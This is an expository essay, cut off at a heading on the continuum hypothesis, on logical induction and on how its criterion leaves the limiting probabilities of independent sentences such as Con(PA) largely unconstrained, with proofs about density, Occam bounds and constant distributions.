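# The missing account of good logical priors in logical induction

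## Logical inductors and the sentences that no proof settles

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both a standard that such probabilities should meet and an algorithm that meets it. When a proof or disproof eventually settles a statement, its probability goes to 1 or 0. The method also gives a final probability to statements that the axioms in use neither prove nor disprove, but nothing in it explains why that probability is a good one. It lacks an account of good *logical priors*. A logical prior is an assignment of probabilities to sentences or theories that expresses belief before, or without, a proof.

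Uncertainty about mathematics is common. Nobody has the computing power to work out the 10^100th digit of π in a reasonable time, and most people, asked whether it is a 7, would put the probability at about one in ten. Yet *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that nothing random is going on, and the claim that the digit is a 7 is either true or false. Someone who knows the definition of π already has all the information needed to determine the digit and lacks only the time to compute it. An unseen coin toss is different, since no amount of thinking reveals how the coin landed.

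The ordinary laws of probability do not allow this *logical uncertainty*. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then arithmetic proves it, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Under the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so anyone who obeys them and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

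Enough computation would settle the question about π. For other sentences, no amount would.

### Independent sentences and models of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check whether a string is a correct proof. If we number the strings, statements about proofs become statements about numbers, which PA can express. One of them is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, meaning that for every n, no proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms has n or fewer symbols.

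Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove Con(PA). PA cannot refute Con(PA) either. Its axioms are true of the whole numbers, so its theorems are too, and refuting Con(PA) would mean proving the false statement that PA proves a contradiction. Con(PA) is therefore an *independent sentence* of PA, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Independence is relative to a *base theory*, meaning the axioms whose theorems the reasoner gradually sees. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves Con(PA) but cannot prove its own consistency.

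Logicians classify sentences by the pattern of "every" and "some" at the front. A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for every n, a checkable fact holds", where a program can do the check for each n. Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, and so is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds". For example, the claim that a certain program eventually stops on every input means that for every input n, there is a number of steps m after which the program has stopped. A single n that fails the check refutes a Π1 sentence, but failing to find an m for some n after finitely many tries doesn't refute a Π2 sentence, because a larger m may work.

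Even if PA is consistent, Con(PA) is false in some models of PA, which are the structures in which all its axioms hold. The *standard model* consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), we can add the denial of Con(PA) to the axioms without contradiction, and the resulting theory, like every consistent theory of this kind, has a model. In that model, some object counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. This object must lie beyond all the ordinary numbers, because PA proves of each ordinary number, one at a time, that it codes no such proof. A model with such extra elements is called *nonstandard*.

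If a Π1 sentence fails for some ordinary number, PA can check that number and so refute the sentence. Every Π1 sentence independent of PA is therefore true of the ordinary numbers and fails only in nonstandard models. For Π2 sentences, we can't infer truth from independence. We can write both Con(PA) and its denial in Π2 form by adding a quantifier over an unused variable. Both are independent of PA, but only Con(PA) is true in the standard model.

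### Prices, traders and exploitation

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner posts prices for sentences and offers to buy or sell shares at those prices.

A logical inductor receives new information from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day, always including everything from the days before. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Theorems that have only long proofs appear late, and sentences independent of PA never appear, nor do their negations.

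A *trader* is a strategy for betting against the posted prices. For each day, it specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning that a program can compute the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because a sentence can refer to its own price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every possible price. If its orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither.

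Most sentences are still undecided while the trader holds its shares, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every *world* that is still open on a given day. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is open if it respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes true everything that the deductive process has output so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds open on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

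Suppose that the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and that the deductive process outputs this theorem on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By the end of day 9 it has spent 450 cents, and it is down by that amount in the open worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the theorem rules out those worlds, so every share is worth 100 cents in every remaining open world. The trader is now up 50 cents for each share it has bought, which comes to 500 cents on day 10 and 50,000 cents on day 1,000. Its gains grow without limit, although it never stood to lose more than 450 cents.

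A trader can also exploit prices for sentences that never pay out. Suppose Con(PA) costs 20 cents and its denial costs 30 cents. One share of each costs 50 cents, and in every open world exactly one of the two is worth 100 cents, so the trader gains 50 cents and can repeat the trade the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues make the point with two unprovable sentences. PA proves that at least one of them is true, and the trader does not need to know which. This trade does little to determine either price, because it stops being profitable once the two prices add up to 100 cents, whether they are 20 and 80 or 60 and 40.

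The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that meets this requirement. The idea descends from the "Dutch book" arguments of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability around the 1930s by arguing that people whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Taken literally, the old requirement is too strict for anyone who has to compute, because a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such a set of bets. The new criterion covers only bets that an efficient program can find, and a reasoner fails it only if the losses are unlimited.

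The logical induction criterion is still strict enough to give the common-sense answer about π. Suppose the market kept charging 5 cents a share for claims that some very distant digit is a 7. If about one such claim in ten is true, a trader that kept buying would gain an average of 5 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, if no efficient method can pick out the 7s better than chance, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows. The deductive process may not reach these digits until much later, when the price of each claim moves to $0 or $1.

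### How the published algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, some computable prices meet the criterion. The prices must hold up against infinitely many traders, so they merge all the traders into one opponent and then find prices from which that opponent cannot profit.

The algorithm first lists the traders. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes within a time limit of the required kind, so the algorithm pairs every program with every such limit and stops the program when its time is up. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list, and whoever writes the algorithm chooses the order. Trader number ℓ makes no trades before day ℓ, so only finitely many traders are active at once.

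For every whole number b, the algorithm then makes a copy of trader ℓ with a budget of b dollars, which is the most the copy can lose. It scales down the copy's orders whenever they could push its losses past b in some open world, and stops the copy once the original trader's losses have reached b. The algorithm needs a copy for every b because a trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, but the bound isn't known in advance. When b is large enough, the budget never restricts the copy's trades, so they are exactly the same as the original's.

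Now the algorithm adds the copies together into a single *trading firm*. The copy of trader ℓ with budget b enters with weight

2^(-ℓ-b)

so that trader 3 with a budget of 2 dollars, for instance, contributes 1/32 of its orders. These weights keep the firm's possible losses finite. Each copy loses at most b dollars, so the firm loses at most the sum of b × 2^(-ℓ-b) over all ℓ and b, which comes to 2 dollars. At the same time every copy keeps a fixed positive weight. If trader 3 with its 2 dollars made unlimited gains, the firm would collect 1/32 of them, less at most 2 dollars for the losses of all the others, and that is still unlimited. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too. It is enough to defeat the firm.

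The algorithm still has to set each day's prices, and it can compute how the firm would respond to any prices it might post. A rule could raise the price of a sentence if the firm would buy it and lower the price if the firm would sell it, while keeping the price between 0 and 1 dollar. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule would leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the firm trades at all, it only buys at 1 dollar or sells at 0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

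The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down. The algorithm therefore tries sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(-n) dollars on day n, whichever world is the true one. The firm's total gains over all days are then at most 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does.

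This algorithm is far too slow to use for learning about π, and Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model of good reasoning, not as a tool. Its existence proves that computable prices can meet the criterion, and such prices have every property that follows from it.

### Where the prices end up

One consequence is that the price of every sentence φ converges to a single number, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as P∞(φ). Suppose instead that the price of φ forever swung between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it each time the price rose above 60, gaining at least 20 cents per swing, so its total gain would grow without limit. In the full proof, the trader buys and sells in amounts that vary gradually with the price, so that its orders are continuous. It also never holds more than one share,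 because a trader counts as exploiting the market only if its possible losses are bounded, and one that bought 10 shares in one dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after would risk more and more.

The prices converge, but no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to 1 dollar. Such a function would yield a program that decides which sentences are theorems, and no such program exists for a theory as strong as PA. The limit is *limit-computable*, meaning that a computable sequence of guesses approaches it, but no program can determine in general when the guesses are close.

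The limiting prices are also *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, express this in terms of *completions*. A completion of PA is a consistent extension of it that settles every sentence. By the *limit coherence* theorem, P∞ amounts to a probability distribution over the completions of the base theory, and P∞(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from that distribution contains φ.

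The proof relies on a result of the logician Haim Gaifman from 1964, which reduces coherence to three conditions. Theorems must have probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0, and when the axioms rule out that φ and ψ are both true, the probability of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their separate probabilities. A failure of any of these would hand some trader an endless supply of profit:

- If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the deductive process to output the theorem and then buy a share every day, for a gain of 10 cents each time. With a refutable sentence whose price stayed above zero, it would sell instead.
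- If φ settled at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 60, a trader could buy the combined sentence for 60 cents and sell the other two for 70. Once the deductive process has ruled out that both are true, the shares cancel in every open world, and the trader keeps 10 cents each time.

These profits cannot exist in a market that meets the criterion, so the three conditions hold.

For PA, Yuan describes coherent probabilities as uncertainty about which model of the axioms is the "true" natural numbers. Every model settles every sentence, so it belongs to exactly one completion. The sentences that are true in the standard model form one completion. Others contain the denial of Con(PA) and have only nonstandard models. If P∞ gives Con(PA) a probability of 70%, then 30% of its probability lies on completions that are false in the standard model.

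A logical inductor need not move away from such completions as it learns more, although in one respect it does learn to trust PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA yields no contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 dollar. But they add that this does not make the limiting probability of Con(PA) equal to 1, or even high, although some logicians hold that certainty about the instances should carry over to the universal statement.

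A coherent distribution can give Con(PA) a probability of 99% or 1% and still agree with every proof and refutation in PA. The limit of a logical inductor is one of many coherent distributions, and coherence doesn't explain what makes one of them reasonable.

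## How much of the limit the criterion fixes

The logical induction criterion implies that the probabilities of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences converge to 0. It also implies that the limiting probabilities of independent sentences lie strictly between 0 and 1, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call *non-dogmatism*.

Suppose the price of Con(PA) sank towards zero. A trader with 1 dollar could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, a second when it fell below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. All the purchases together cost less than the dollar. PA never refutes Con(PA), so on every day some open world makes it true and each share worth a dollar. After a thousand purchases, the trader's shares are worth 1,000 dollars in such a world. The trader therefore exploits the market, so the price cannot go to zero. A trader who buys the denial of Con(PA)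 in the same way keeps the price of Con(PA) from going to 1.

Non-dogmatism resembles Cromwell's rule in statistics, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic leaves open, because someone who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from them. But non-dogmatism applies only to the limit, so logical inductors can break the rule on particular days. For example, if we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day.

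A reasoner can give every axiom of an infinitely axiomatized theory, such as ZFC, a positive probability and still give the whole theory a probability of zero. For example, a reasoner that started with no axioms and gave each axiom of ZFC an independent chance of 50% would give the first ten together a chance of about one in a thousand, and all of them together a chance of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor avoids this if a program can list the theory's axioms and the theory is consistent with what the inductor already accepts. The probability that the first n axioms all hold then stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

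### A floor that differs from one inductor to the next

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a bound on how close to 0 or 1 an independent sentence can come:

C × 2^(-κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 - C × 2^(-κ(φ))

Here κ(φ) is the *prefix complexity* of φ, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant. *Logical Induction* calls these *Occam bounds* because the guarantee is stronger for simpler sentences, with each extra bit of complexity halving the lower bound. If the shortest program for φ had 20 bits and C were one in a thousand, P∞(φ) would be at least about one in a billion and at most about one minus a billionth.

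The bounds leave almost the whole range open and are nearly symmetric. A program that prints φ needs only a few more bits to print the negation of φ, so the two sentences have nearly the same lower bound.

The constant C depends on the inductor. To see why, we can suppose that for every k-bit program that prints a sentence, the bargain-hunting trader budgets 2^(-k) dollars to spend on that sentence. The budgets total at most 1 dollar because, in the programming languages used to define prefix complexity, no program is the beginning of another. With a budget of B dollars for φ, the trader buys one share when the price falls below B/2, another when it falls below B/4, and so on.

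Suppose that in some market this trader's net worth never exceeds 3 dollars in any open world. It has spent at most 1 dollar, and every share of φ pays 1 dollar in a world where φ is true, so it never holds more than four shares of φ. It therefore never makes the fifth purchase, so the price of φ cannot settle below B/32, and C can be 1/32 in this market. If the trader's net worth reached 20 dollars in another market, the same reasoning would give a C of only about one in four million. The criterion requires only that the trader's gains have some finite bound.

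The choice of programming language is arbitrary too. Garrabrant and colleagues note that switching to another universal language changes the bounds by at most a constant factor, which C can absorb. The theorem holds in every such language but does not determine a probability for Con(PA) in any of them.

### Choosing the limit in advance

We can choose a value between the floor and the ceiling, then build a logical inductor that converges to it, so logical inductors need not all converge to the same value.

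The proof is easiest for *universal inductors*, which Garrabrant introduced in *Universal Inductors* (2016). A universal inductor is a logical inductor with no axioms. Its sentences are about an unknown infinite string of 0s and 1s. They include "the first bit is a 1", "the second bit is a 1", and every combination of these with "and", "or" and "not". The deductive process outputs nothing, so the inductor never receives any of the bits. Its prices form a probability distribution over infinite strings on every day, whereas an ordinary logical inductor's prices need to form a probability distribution only in the limit.

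We obtain an inductor for PA by matching each bit with a sentence of arithmetic and conditioning on the theorems as they arrive. Conditioning on a theorem means discarding the strings in which its bit is 0 and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. *What are Universal Inductors, Again* points out that this also works for ZFC or any other such theory, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor conditioned on further consistent sentences is a logical inductor for the larger theory. The post also constructs a universal inductor explicitly. By any given day, the active traders have referred to only finitely many bits. If the furthest of these is the second bit, the algorithm only needs to price the four beginnings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and it treats all later bits as fair coin tosses.

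For any finite list of cases of which exactly one must be true, such as those four beginnings, and any positive rational targets for the cases that sum to 1, some universal inductor has exactly those targets as its limiting probabilities. *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence* proves this by adding one more trader to the trading firm of the published algorithm. MIRI (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the post in its November 2016 newsletter.

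Let φ be "the first bit is a 1", let the target be 0.9, and suppose that the price of φ is stuck at 80 cents. The extra trader buys one share a day. Each share brings a gain of 20 cents if φ is true and a loss of 80 cents if φ is false. At the target odds of nine to one, the day's trade is worth

0.9 × 20 - 0.1 × 80 = +10 cents.

This trader would not exploit an ordinary market. Nothing ever rules out the worlds in which φ is false, and in those worlds the trader has lost 80 dollars after a hundred days, 800 dollars after a thousand, and so on without bound. The criterion therefore allows the price to stay at 80 cents forever. The original trading firm contains only budgeted copies of this trader, whereas the new algorithm adds it at full weight and without a budget.

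The algorithm now looks for prices from which the enlarged firm cannot profit. As before, it holds the firm's total gains to at most 1 dollar in every open world. Since the original firm can lose at most 2 dollars, the extra trader can never be more than 3 dollars up, whether φ is true or false.

If the trader is at most 3 dollars up in both cases, its average gain is also at most 3 dollars, whatever odds we use to weight the cases. But at nine to one, with a price of 80 cents, the average rises by 10 cents a day and reaches 3.10 dollars on day 31. So the price can't stay at 80 cents.

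A price could also wander around without getting stuck, and the trader's orders have to vary continuously with it. In the full proof the trader therefore buys 0.9 - p shares when the price is p dollars, and sells if that number is negative. At the target odds each share is worth 0.9 - p dollars more than it costs, so the day's trade is worth

(0.9 - p) × (0.9 - p) = (0.9 - p)² dollars.

This amount is never negative, and its sum over all days is at most 3 dollars. Each day the price is 10 cents or more from the target adds at least one cent to the sum, so there can be at most 300 such days. Similarly, the price can be off by a cent or more on at most 30,000 days. The price therefore converges to 90 cents.

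The new market also still meets the criterion, because the extra trader can lose only a limited amount to the other traders. Its average position at the target odds never falls below zero, and its position if φ is true never exceeds 3 dollars, so its position if φ is false is at least -27 dollars (0.9 × 3 = 0.1 × 27). By the same reasoning, it can lose at most 33 cents if φ is true. The enlarged firm gains at most 1 dollar, so the original firm gains at most 28 dollars. No efficiently computable trader exploits the market as long as the original firm's gains are bounded.

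If the target were 1 instead of 0.9, the average would give no weight to the case in which φ is false, so nothing would bound the trader's losses in that case. This agrees with non-dogmatism, which rules out a limit of 1 for φ.

For a longer list of cases, the trader buys a number of shares in each case equal to its target minus its price. The value of the trader's position, averaged using the target odds, then rises each day by the sum of the squared differences, and the rest of the argument is the same.

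The extra trader also works in a market over PA if PA can't rule out any case on the list. For example, PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, so is PA. This leaves three cases: both theories are consistent, only PA is, or neither is. If ZFC is consistent, PA can't rule out any of the three. In the limit, one logical inductor over PA gives probability 98% to both being consistent and 1% to each of the other cases. Another gives 98% to neither being consistent. Both give probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and no efficient trader exploits either of them.

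We can get as close as we like to any distribution over infinite strings in this way. For finitely many questions that each depend on finitely many bits, we can split the possibilities by those bits and choose rational targets near the probabilities we want. The limits are *dense* in this sense. The proof's author knew of no earlier construction of a logical inductor with a known limiting probability for even one independent sentence.

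The Occam bounds therefore cannot use a single constant C for all inductors. For a given independent sentence φ, we can choose any target probability above zero, however small. C × 2^(-κ(φ)) must be no greater than the target, and κ(φ) does not depend on the target, so C has to shrink as the target does.

### Limits that no inductor has

The same post proves a companion theorem that restricts the limit as a whole. It uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event may depend on infinitely many bits. By this measure, some distributions are as far as possible from the limit of every universal inductor.

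A distribution can be certain of an infinite string x that is not limit-computable. If the limit P∞ of some universal inductor gave x a positive probability, say 6%, the probabilities of longer and longer beginnings of x would shrink towards 6%. Some beginning would have a probability below 8%, and given that beginning, x would have a probability above 75%. Each later bit of x would therefore be the value that P∞ makes more likely, given that beginning.

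We could then find each bit of x by guessing, each day, whichever value the inductor's current prices make more likely given the same beginning. The prices converge, and the right value has a limiting probability above 75%, so our guess for each bit would eventually be correct and stay correct. That would make x limit-computable, which it isn't. So P∞ gives x probability 0, while the distribution that is certain of x gives it probability 1.

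True arithmetic is a string of this kind. In a fixed list of all the sentences of arithmetic, its nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence is true in the standard model and 0 if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences, whereas every limit-computable set has a formula that defines it. A logical inductor over PA therefore gives probability 0 to the completion that consists of all the true sentences.

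This is compatible with density. For any million true sentences, some inductor ends up 99.9% sure that all of them are true. But if we keep adding truths until we have included them all, the probability that they all hold shrinks to zero. This doesn't happen with the axioms of a consistent theory like ZFC, because a program can list them, which is impossible for the truths of arithmetic.

In one sense, then, inductor limits are rare. There are only countably many computer programs, and so only countably many limits of computable inductors, among uncountably many coherent distributions. The finite sets of whole numbers are a good comparison. A finite set can match the even numbers up to a million, or up to any other point, and still miss infinitely many of them. An inductor limit can likewise match any distribution on finitely many questions and differ from it completely on an event that involves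 infinitely many. (Garrabrant left open whether any two limits of universal inductors must dominate each other, meaning that each gives every finite string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it.)

The total variation theorem excludes certain distributions over complete theories, but it does not help determine how likely Con(PA) is. For a single independent sentence, and for any finite list of cases, the criterion still allows every set of positive rational probabilities that sum to 1.

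### The limit fails the criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that if a market posts the same prices every day, some efficient trader exploits it, even when those prices are the limit of a logical inductor.

An infinite string of bits has 2^m possible beginnings of length m, and exactly one of them is right. If fixed prices for claims about these beginnings did not add up to 1 dollar, a trader could make a riskless profit every day. If they do, at least one claim costs no more than 2^(-m) dollars.

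Each day the trader sells whatever it holds and spends 1 dollar on the next beginning in a list of all the finite beginnings. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When a beginning costs a millionth of a dollar, the trader buys a million shares, and its net worth is then almost a million dollars in the open worlds where that beginning is right. Cheaper beginnings come later in the list, so the trader's possible net worth has no upper bound, which is enough to meet the definition of exploitation.

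The unlimited gains can even occur in a single world. If a string starts with the cheaper first bit and always continues with the cheaper next bit, its price at least halves with each added bit. In the world described by the resulting infinite string, the trader is down a dollar on most days, but occasionally its holdings are worth more than ever before.

This trader can't exploit an actual logical inductor because the inductor's prices keep moving. Someone who spends a dollar on a million shares loses 50 cents if the price falls from a millionth of a dollar to half a millionth before they can sell. When prices are fixed, the trader can hold enormous positions without that risk.

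A similar argument applies to PA, but the sentences must be chosen carefully. The post builds its tree of possibilities from consistency statements, such as Con(PA) and the statement that PA together with Con(PA) is consistent. A comment under the post points out that the second statement implies the first, so some combinations are impossible. The comment suggests using self-referential sentences for which every combination remains possible.

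The fixed prices in the argument can be coherent, but they fail the criterion because they price some beginnings too low for a market whose prices never change. The criterion therefore applies to the path that prices take, and a limit can meet or fail it only when the same limiting prices are posted at every step. The path also matters when logical inductors are averaged. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor, and Garrabrant's *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* (2016) gives a counterexample.

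The construction uses a sequence of sentences about prices. The nth sentence, φn, is true exactly when the first inductor prices φn below 50 cents on day n. As n grows, that price approaches 50 cents, because traders could profit if it stayed clearly above or below that. Garrabrant builds the second inductor to withstand traders with much more computing time, enough to work out the first inductor's prices. Its price for φn on day n is therefore close to 1 dollar if φn is true and close to 0 if φn is false. The average of the two prices is about 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A simple trader can buy φn whenever the average is above 50 cents and sell whenever it is below, for a profit of about 25 cents each time. PA eventually settles every φn, so the two inductors agree about all these sentences in the limit, and the average fails the criterion only because of its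 prices before the limit.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* treats its result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore a trader's unlimited gains unless they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The world in the example has no finite description, and it may be unreasonable to demand protection in such worlds. If a program could list the world's bits, non-dogmatism for infinite lists would keep the limiting probability of every initial segment above some fixed positive number, and the trader's gains in that world would be bounded.

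The other suggestion is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if its net worth tends to infinity in some world. The net worth of the trader in the example jumps up and falls back instead. The comment under the post sketches an argument that fixed prices fail this weaker test too. A trader picks sentences one after another so that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(-n) dollars a share, and it spends 2^(-n) dollars on that conjunction. Each purchase buys at least one share, and all the purchases together cost at most 1 dollar. If all the sentences are true, every share pays out, so the trader's net worth grows without limit and never falls back.

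In an online discussion in 2021, Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, reported unpublished work on a weaker criterion that does allow fixed prices. He credited Eisenstat with most of the work on finding the proof. The weaker criterion makes a difference if we consider a single deductive process, because prices that give every theorem of PA its final value from day 1 can meet it. But setting such prices requires already knowing which theorems will be proved.

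Demski argued that the interesting requirement is a universal one, under which a rule that sets prices from whatever the deductive process has output so far must meet the criterion for every possible deductive process. Such a rule cannot have the final prices built in, since a different process would output different theorems. Demski recalled from memory that any rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, but allowed that this result might need further technical assumptions. If the result is right, the dispute over fixed prices makes little difference to which methods of reasoning count as acceptable.

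The universal requirement leaves the limiting prices of independent sentences just as free. We can instruct the extra trader with the 90% target to stop on the day the deductive process proves or refutes φ. By then it has made only finitely many trades, so it can't stop the market from meeting the original criterion. The resulting rule meets that criterion for every consistent deductive process, and the price of φ still converges to 90 cents whenever the process never settles φ.

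## The view that any unexploitable limit will do

The density theorem shows that logical inductors over PA can converge to almost any probability for Con(PA). One response is that all of these probabilities are equally reasonable, so perhaps no account of good logical priors is missing. On this permissive view, a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit does not need to justify the limits of those prices any further.

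### What betting arguments leave free

The permissive view comes from the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti. It relies on their converse, which is that nobody can construct a set of bets certain to lose money for someone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability.

Suppose that Alice prices a share in Con(PA) at 1 cent and a share in its denial at 99 cents. If a bookmaker buys a share in Con(PA) from her, she gains 1 cent if PA is inconsistent and loses 99 cents if it is consistent. Weighted by her own probabilities, the trade is worth

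0.99 × 1 - 0.01 × 99 = 0 cents.

Every trade at her prices averages out to zero in this way, and so does every combination of trades. A combination that lost money in both cases would have a negative average, so none exists. The same holds for Bob, who prices Con(PA) at 99 cents.

The threat of a sure loss therefore gives neither of them a reason to change their probabilities. De Finetti took this permissive view furthest, holding that there is no objectively correct probability to discover and that two people with coherent but different probabilities simply have different opinions.

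Critics object that this view permits beliefs anyone would call crazy. Subjectivists often reply that evidence brings people into agreement. If Alice is 1% sure and Bob 99% sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time rather than half the time, a few thousand tosses will bring them close to agreement. This reply fails for Con(PA), because no theorem of PA is evidence for or against it. If Alice is 1% sure of Con(PA) and Bob 99% sure, they can read proofs in PA forever and stay 98 percentage points apart, and a consistent permissivist also has to accept this.

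*Logical Induction* adapts the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. They design their method to have only two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books that someone could construct in practice, and prove that ten more follow. They count this in the criterion's favour, much as other writers count the good properties of Bayesian probability in favour of the original betting argument. But they call the method a partial solution, and claim only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. The permissive view goes further than they do, and holds that prices need no other defence if no trader can exploit them.

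That step is harder to justify under the logical induction criterion than under de Finetti's test. Under de Finetti's test, a sure loss of one cent is enough to show that a reasoner is irrational. Under the logical induction criterion, a reasoner can sell "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day for a billion years and still pass, as long as the selling eventually stops. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the prices on a given day are good. The limiting prices meet a stricter standard, because they are coherent and so also pass de Finetti's test, even against a bookmaker who knows every theorem of PA.

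The new criterion is in one respect stricter than de Finetti's. His argument rules out only prices that lose money in every possible case, so it allows someone to price Con(PA) at zero, since giving away shares in it loses a dollar a share if PA is consistent but nothing if it isn't. A logical inductor's price can't settle at zero, because the criterion counts a trader's unlimited gains even if they occur in only some of the open worlds. Anyone who welcomes non-dogmatism already requires more than avoiding a sure loss, and it is fair to ask why they require nothing further.

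### The claim that these probabilities do not matter

Another defence is that it doesn't matter whether all the limits are reasonable. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2018) proposed a simpler rival to logical induction. It uses the universal prior, a probability distribution over strings of bits that favours strings with short programs. We let the Nth bit stand for the Nth sentence of arithmetic, search through PA's proofs in order of length, and update the prior whenever we find a proof or refutation. cousin_it meant this for questions that PA can settle, such as those about the digits of π, and did not try to make the probabilities of sentences like Con(PA) converge, because many such sentences "are basically hallucinations. Who cares what their probabilities are."

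cousin_it retracted the post because of an error on another point. The proposal assumed that the universal prior learns every computable regularity in the bits it receives. Vanessa Kosoy objected in a comment that the result she knew of covers the prediction of later bits from all the earlier ones, and not arbitrary relationships between bits. cousin_it then found a simple prior for which the corresponding assumption fails. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the odd ones random, and that the odd-numbered bits are all 0 and the even ones random. If every bit it sees is a 0, its probability that the even bits are all 0 goes back and forth between a half and a third forever. None of this affects the remark about independent sentences, which has to stand or fall on its own.

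The remark combines a claim about facts with a claim about usefulness. Calling a sentence a hallucination suggests that no fact could make its probability right or wrong, and asking who cares suggests that no decision would depend on such a fact even if there were one.

### Independent Π1 sentences are true

A probability for Con(PA) can be more or less accurate, because Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence independent of PA, and any such sentence is true of the ordinary numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although this general claim cannot be proved in PA. If the program output 5 on input 4,312, a proof in PA could verify that run step by step and refute the claim.

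The argument requires only that PA gets finite calculations right, which much weaker theories also do. We have to trust PA further only to be sure that it doesn't refute Con(PA), and so that Con(PA) is independent of PA. If we do trust it, Con(PA) is true, so Alice's 1% is off by 99 percentage points and Bob's 99% is off by one.

The argument shows what the final price of an independent Π1 sentence should be, but it is of limited use to someone who is still setting prices. To know that a Π1 sentence is independent of PA, we have to know that PA doesn't refute it, which already implies that the sentence is true. If PA has so far neither proved nor refuted a Π1 sentence, there may be a counterexample that nobody has reached, so a price below 1 dollar makes sense. A reasoner that only watches PA's theorems arrive can never be sure that PA won't later refute a sentence that is in fact independent.

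It also does not extend beyond Π1 sentences. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is a Π2 sentence: for every n there is a pair of primes larger than n that differ by 2. If PA neither proved nor refuted it, the conjecture could be true, or it could be false, with a last pair of twin primes that no finite check could identify as the last.

Many logicians would still say that one of them is correct. *Formalism 25* (2025) reports that Gaifman, whose 1964 theorem underlies the coherence of logical inductors, is a realist about truth values, and it describes this position as holding that every sentence of PA is objectively true or false, even if PA can't decide it. On this view, the limiting price of an independent Π2 sentence can be far from the truth, but nobody can tell from the sentence's independence whether the price is too high or too low.

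### The continuum hypothesis

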